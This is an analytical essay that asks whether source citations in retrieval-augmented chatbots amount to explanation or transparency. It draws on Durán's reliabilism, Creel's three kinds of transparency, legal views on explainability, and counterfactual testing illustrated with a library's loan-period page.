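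There is a good practical argument for counting source attribution as transparency. A regulator wants some form of transparency now, but a model's account of itself may be wrong, and tracing its internal steps can take an expert hours for one short prompt. A citation takes little effort to produce, and anyone can check it. It also helps the company fix errors. If an assistant quotes last year's price and links to last year's price list, the company knows which file to replace.

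Vendors make a similar case. Vectara's *The Importance of Explainability in Enterprise RAG* promotes the company's RAG software and promises that explainable AI lets managers understand the "what" and the "why" behind results. The first feature it offers for this purpose is citations, followed by monitoring tools and a searchable chat history. Vectara expects models to keep making things up for at least two more years, so customers need a way to catch errors. This is a strong reason to provide citations, but customers can use them to catch an error without learning why the model made it.

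AWS itself is more careful than either. Under "explainability", its 2024 guide recommends training data attribution and chain-of-thought prompting for explaining an output. It then recommends RAG to customers who want to see where information came from, and says the sources improve transparency and reduce hallucinations, but doesn't say they explain the model. AWS's *Responsible AI* lists explainability and transparency separately. It gives the example of an AI adviser that must be able to explain the reasoning behind its investment recommendations, which it says requires interpretability techniques.

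AWS's *Citation*, a reference page for programmers, goes further and describes citations as linking a response to the documents that "informed" it, which is a claim about cause. The 2024 guide has a better phrase for retrieved passages, "possible attribution sources".

Citations are useful and explanations are hard to get, as the practical argument shows, but that doesn't make a citation an explanation. If a garage can't find out why a car keeps stalling and hands over its full service history instead, the owner has something useful but still doesn't know why the car stalls. It is also now possible to score the inputs to a language model. ContextCite does this for each retrieved sentence, so Craig's team could deliver citations together with estimates of their influence. Craig's complaint about the raw prompt also applies in reverse to a citation, which shows what supports an answer but not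 what happened.

### Justification in place of explanation

A more modest defence of sources is that they can help justify an output, even if they don't explain the model. An explanation tells people why the system produced an output, while a justification gives them good reason to believe it or act on it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute suggests that doctors and patients often care less about a model's mathematics than about whether proper testing has shown that it behaves reliably.

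In medicine, evidence that a drug works justifies using it, even if no one knows how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Trusting a supposed mechanism too much can even do harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

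Some people suggest that putting interpretability first in medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice", because it may mean using less accurate systems. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report this suggestion in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* and defend interpretability against it. An earlier version, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that doctors have avoided diagnostic tools that reduce errors, partly because the tools gave no reasons.

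Sources might overcome some of this reluctance without explaining the model, because a doctor can compare a recommendation with the guideline it cites. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. A system is less autonomous if a doctor actually checks each recommendation.

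Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops this into a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, so they don't need to see inside it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Reliability is a tendency and not just a track record, so it has to hold for cases that haven't come up yet.

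Durán describes three types of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- its technical performance, including its accuracy and how well its outputs match real data;
- its grounding in scientific practice, including established concepts and expert knowledge;
- the judgement of the communities that debate, test and replicate its results.

People trust microscopes for similar reasons. Their makers use the laws of optics, trained people operate them, and other scientists can accept or reject an observer's reports.

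Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a model's output, and gives a face classifier as an example. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which a face does not show. Durán concludes that the network's output did not justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal.

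Durán also doubts that looking inside the network would have helped, because justifying an output by the same functions that produced it is circular. That is right when someone wants to defend an output, but an internal account can still give good reason to reject one, as LIME did when it showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Durán grants something similar in a footnote, saying that a defender of post-hoc explanations might point out that the face classifier ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime.

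Good and bad systems both cite sources, so a citation is not evidence of reliability in Durán's sense. But a reader who opens the cited page and finds the answer there has used the chatbot as a search tool, and the page gives them a reason to believe the answer whether or not the chatbot is reliable. A reader who doesn't open the page is relying on the chatbot, and needs to know how well it has done in tests. In Google's health overviews, for instance, how well the cited pages supported an answer was almost unrelated to the answer's medical quality.

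Test results don't always carry over to new settings either. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best diagnoses. Similarly, a chatbot's good record on astronomy is weak evidence that its answers about refund rules are correct.

### The comparison with human experts

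People can't fully explain their own decisions, so it may seem unfair to demand that a model do so. Debevoise's lawyers give the example of a loan officer who turns down an application. The officer may not know how much their general view of the economy affected the decision, or why the applicant's income from a side business seemed doubtful. Lawyers on a hiring committee may disagree about why they chose a candidate, and nobody expects them to state how much weight they gave to grades, body language or a knowledge of Arabic.

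The lawyers therefore divide explainability into five kinds and ask which ones a decision requires. The last column below shows how their division applies to a citation in a RAG system.

| Kind | What people come to understand | What a citation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The steps that people and the AI took | Very little; a log would show more |
| Design | The model's purpose, training and main features | Nothing |
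| Data | The data used to train and operate the model, where it came from and why it suits the task | The identity of a document that the system supplied |
| Model | The internal mechanisms that caused the output | Nothing |
| Rationale | The factors that weighed most in the output | The name of a factor, but only if the document was one |

The lawyers argue that model explainability is often unnecessary. Someone refused a mortgage needs to know the main reasons, but not the exact weight of every factor, to correct a mistake or apply again. US credit law requires the lender to state those reasons. The lawyers conclude that most decisions by generative AI can already be about as explainable as people expect human decisions to be.

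They imagine a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and names the two factors that weighed most, and they ask whether a human reviewer could do any better. Their argument depends on the tool naming those factors correctly, which they simply assume. Elsewhere in the article, they warn that a language model's account of its own output will almost certainly be inaccurate. That may be too pessimistic, since self-explanations do help observers predict what a model will do. Still, someone has to check that those two factors did weigh most in the score, and a link to the applicant's CV doesn't show that.

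Human rationales can be wrong too, as the admissions officers who praised "leadership" show, so it would be unreasonable to demand a complete mechanism from a model while accepting a sentence from a person. But a company can give a model the same application 20 times, change one detail, and be sure that the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. It can't do that with a loan officer. A tested rationale is therefore a higher standard than people usually meet, but it is much easier for a model to meet. A hidden fault may also matter more in a model, because a bank could use the same model for every applicant, whereas one loan officer's quirks affect only some of them.

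### Which kind of transparency a citation supplies

Worledge and colleagues' view that citations support outputs without explaining them could suggest that citations provide no transparency at all. Creel's analysis, published in 2020, shows why that would go too far. It divides the transparency of computational systems into three kinds:

- **functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the rules that turn its inputs into outputs;
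- **structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm;
- **run transparency** is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. An office manager may know that a program puts names in alphabetical order but not know how its code works. A programmer may know both and still not know that this morning's list was missing a page.

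Some faults show up only in a particular run. Creel describes telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can change individual bits of data. The algorithm and the code may both be perfect, so an engineer who studies only those will not find the error. Inspecting the code can also miss bad input. If a program predicts reoffending from arrest records, and police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data, not the code.

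In a RAG system, the retrieved passages are input data, so a citation to one of them provides a little run transparency. The model also received the user's question, the developer's instructions and any passages it didn't cite, and its answer may depend on settings that the user can't see. A full log would cover much more of the run. If software found the cited page after the model had answered, the citation provides no run transparency about the model.

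Tracing an answer to training documents concerns the earlier run that trained the network. Creel includes knowledge of training data under run transparency and gives an example from Google. Researchers there produced images of the features a network used to identify dumbbells, and the images included arms. They suspected that every dumbbell in the training data had an arm holding it. An accurate trace to training documents could reveal similar problems, but a list of documents that merely resemble an answer might not.

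A citation doesn't provide the other two kinds, functional and structural transparency. It doesn't state a rule that connects the page to the answer, or show how the network's weights carry out such a rule. Creel credits LIME with a type of functional transparency because it describes roughly how a model responds to inputs near a particular case. But LIME doesn't reveal the model's structure or anything about the run, so LIME and citations provide different information and neither can replace the other.

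Creel argues that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. A citation may be the right kind for finding an outdated document in a company's files, but it doesn't explain why the model misreads up-to-date documents.

### When links make a system look examined

Partial transparency can also mislead. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They discuss transparency in general, but source links invite the same mistake because they look like footnotes, which readers associate with a careful writer who read the sources before writing.

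Post-hoc explanations face the same criticism. Creel writes that LIME "wraps an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program", but still counts the result as a gain in transparency. In the discussion reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Babic objected that people market such methods as if they let users see inside an opaque model, when they do not.

A hospital's purchasing form might ask whether a chatbot is explainable. The supplier ticks "yes" because every answer comes with citations, and the hospital approves the purchase. The citations make the question look settled, whereas without them someone might have noticed that nobody could explain the answers and asked for tests. Experiments support part of this worry, since even irrelevant links made people trust answers more. Organisations may plausibly also test a system less because it shows sources, but the experiments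 on individual readers can't establish this.

Because of the danger of false transparency, links should not be called explanations. That danger is a poor argument against providing them, though, since better labels would remove much of it. A chatbot could mark one link "passage given to the model" and another "page found after the answer". The supplier could describe the feature as "sources for checking" and leave the box for explainability empty.

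### Two processes behind one citation

A link to a source does not show whether the model used that source to produce its answer. Suppose a library's website lists a 21-day loan period for books. Two chatbots each receive this page, answer "21 days" and cite the page. The first takes the figure from the page. The second produces it from its weights, because an older copy of the page was in its training data, and then picks the page as a suitable source.

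The library then shortens the loan period to 14 days and updates the page. The first chatbot now answers "14 days", but the second still answers "21 days" and links to a page that contradicts that answer. A librarian who had taken the link as an explanation would have expected both answers to change.

If two different processes can produce the same answer and the same citation, the citation can't show which process the model used. Adding more citations of the same kind won't help, and neither will checking more carefully that the cited page supports the answer. A citation can be evidence that the model used a page, but only if the model is more likely to cite a page when it has used it.

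Abbas and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how weak that clue can be. Of the claims they could classify, 8.2% came from memory, and the model cited sources for all of these and for 96% of the rest. The probability that a cited claim came from the passages is therefore

$$\frac{0.918 \times 0.96}{0.918 \times 0.96 + 0.082 \times 1} \approx 0.915$$

A reader should have been 91.8% confident that the claim came from the passages before seeing a citation, and 91.5% confident after seeing one. This high confidence comes from the experiment, not from the link. If the model had attached citations to only 5% of the claims it made from memory, the figure would have risen to 99.5% after seeing a citation, and the link would have been good evidence.

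Durán's theory can apply to the citing process instead of the answer. A reader is justified in believing that a model used a cited page if the system reliably cites the pages its model uses. Developers can test this by changing pages and observing the answers, without understanding the network. The reader has no such justification until they do.

Taken too far, this argument would rule out almost every explanation. LIME could give the same explanation for two networks with different weights. Creel points out that programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways, so knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal which program is running. Yet knowing that a program adds two numbers is important, because it lets someone work out what the program will return for any pair, whichever language it is written in.

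An explanation can safely leave out details that don't affect the question someone is asking. The choice of programming language, for example, doesn't change any sum. But a link leaves out details that do affect the question, such as the difference between the library's two chatbots, which changes the answer as soon as someone edits the page.

### Explanations that support "what if" judgements

An explanation can be good without describing every mechanism, provided that it lets people judge correctly what would have happened if something had been different. "The car stopped because the driver braked" satisfies most people, even though it leaves out the hydraulics, because they can infer that the car would have kept going if the driver had not braked. A mechanic investigating a brake failure needs more detail, such as how the hydraulics work.

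Not everyone accepts this standard. Creel notes that some leading accounts of scientific explanation require people to identify a system's parts and how they interact, so observing only the inputs and outputs of an opaque system would not be enough. Creel also describes Ray Fair's election model, in which a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. The pattern is fairly robust, but later researchers did not consider it a satisfying theory without an account of its causes.

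A scientist is right to want that account, but a rejected loan applicant or a librarian usually has a narrower question, which a correct "what if" judgement may answer completely. The EU's Court of Justice similarly suggested that telling people how different data would have changed a result could be a sufficient explanation.

A source trace can support such judgements, but only with evidence that the answer depends on the source. The librarian could make a test copy of the website, change 21 days to 14, and ask the chatbot about loan periods in 20 different ways. If it answers "14 days" every time, then "it answered 21 days because the page listed 21 days" is a good explanation, because it correctly predicts what the next edit will do. The librarian should also search the site for other pages that mention 21 days, since a forgotten FAQ page could supply the old figure later.

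The explanation holds only for the kinds of change the librarian tested. If the library replaces the clear sentence with a complicated table for books, films and laptops, the chatbot might misread the table.

Developers can also build a system so that the trace is always correct. Suppose the model only picks which record answers the question, and ordinary software then copies the figure into a fixed sentence, such as "You may keep this item for 21 days." The model can't add a number from memory, because it never writes one. A link to the record fully explains where the 21 came from, and changing the figure in the record will change the answer the next time the model picks that record.

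Even in this system, the model's choice of record is opaque. If someone asks about films and receives the loan period for books, the link shows that the model picked the wrong record but not why. The librarian would have to vary the question or study the model to find out. The design also works only for answers that fit a template, which is why most chatbots don't use it.

Training documents rarely support "what if" judgements of this kind, because testing one usually means training the model again.

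The table compares citations, influence scores for text in the context, and accounts of the model's internals. Only citations directly help readers check whether an answer is true. None of the three can establish how often the model will be wrong on other questions. That requires testing the model on many questions like those users will ask.

| Question | A citation | An influence score | An account of internals |
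|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | A reader can check the answer against the page, though the page may be wrong | No; a false page can have a strong influence | Not directly, though it may show that the model was guessing |
| Which source mattered? | It names a candidate; someone has to test whether the model used it | Often, but copies of the same fact and the model's memory can hide a source's role | Sometimes, if it follows information from the source to the answer |
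| What would change the answer? | Only if tests have shown that the answer follows the source | Removing high-scoring text probably would; it is less informative about rewording or reordering | It suggests changes to try, and an experiment has to confirm them |
| Will the model err elsewhere? | No | Rarely; each score covers one answer | It may reveal a fault that affects other answers, but not how often |
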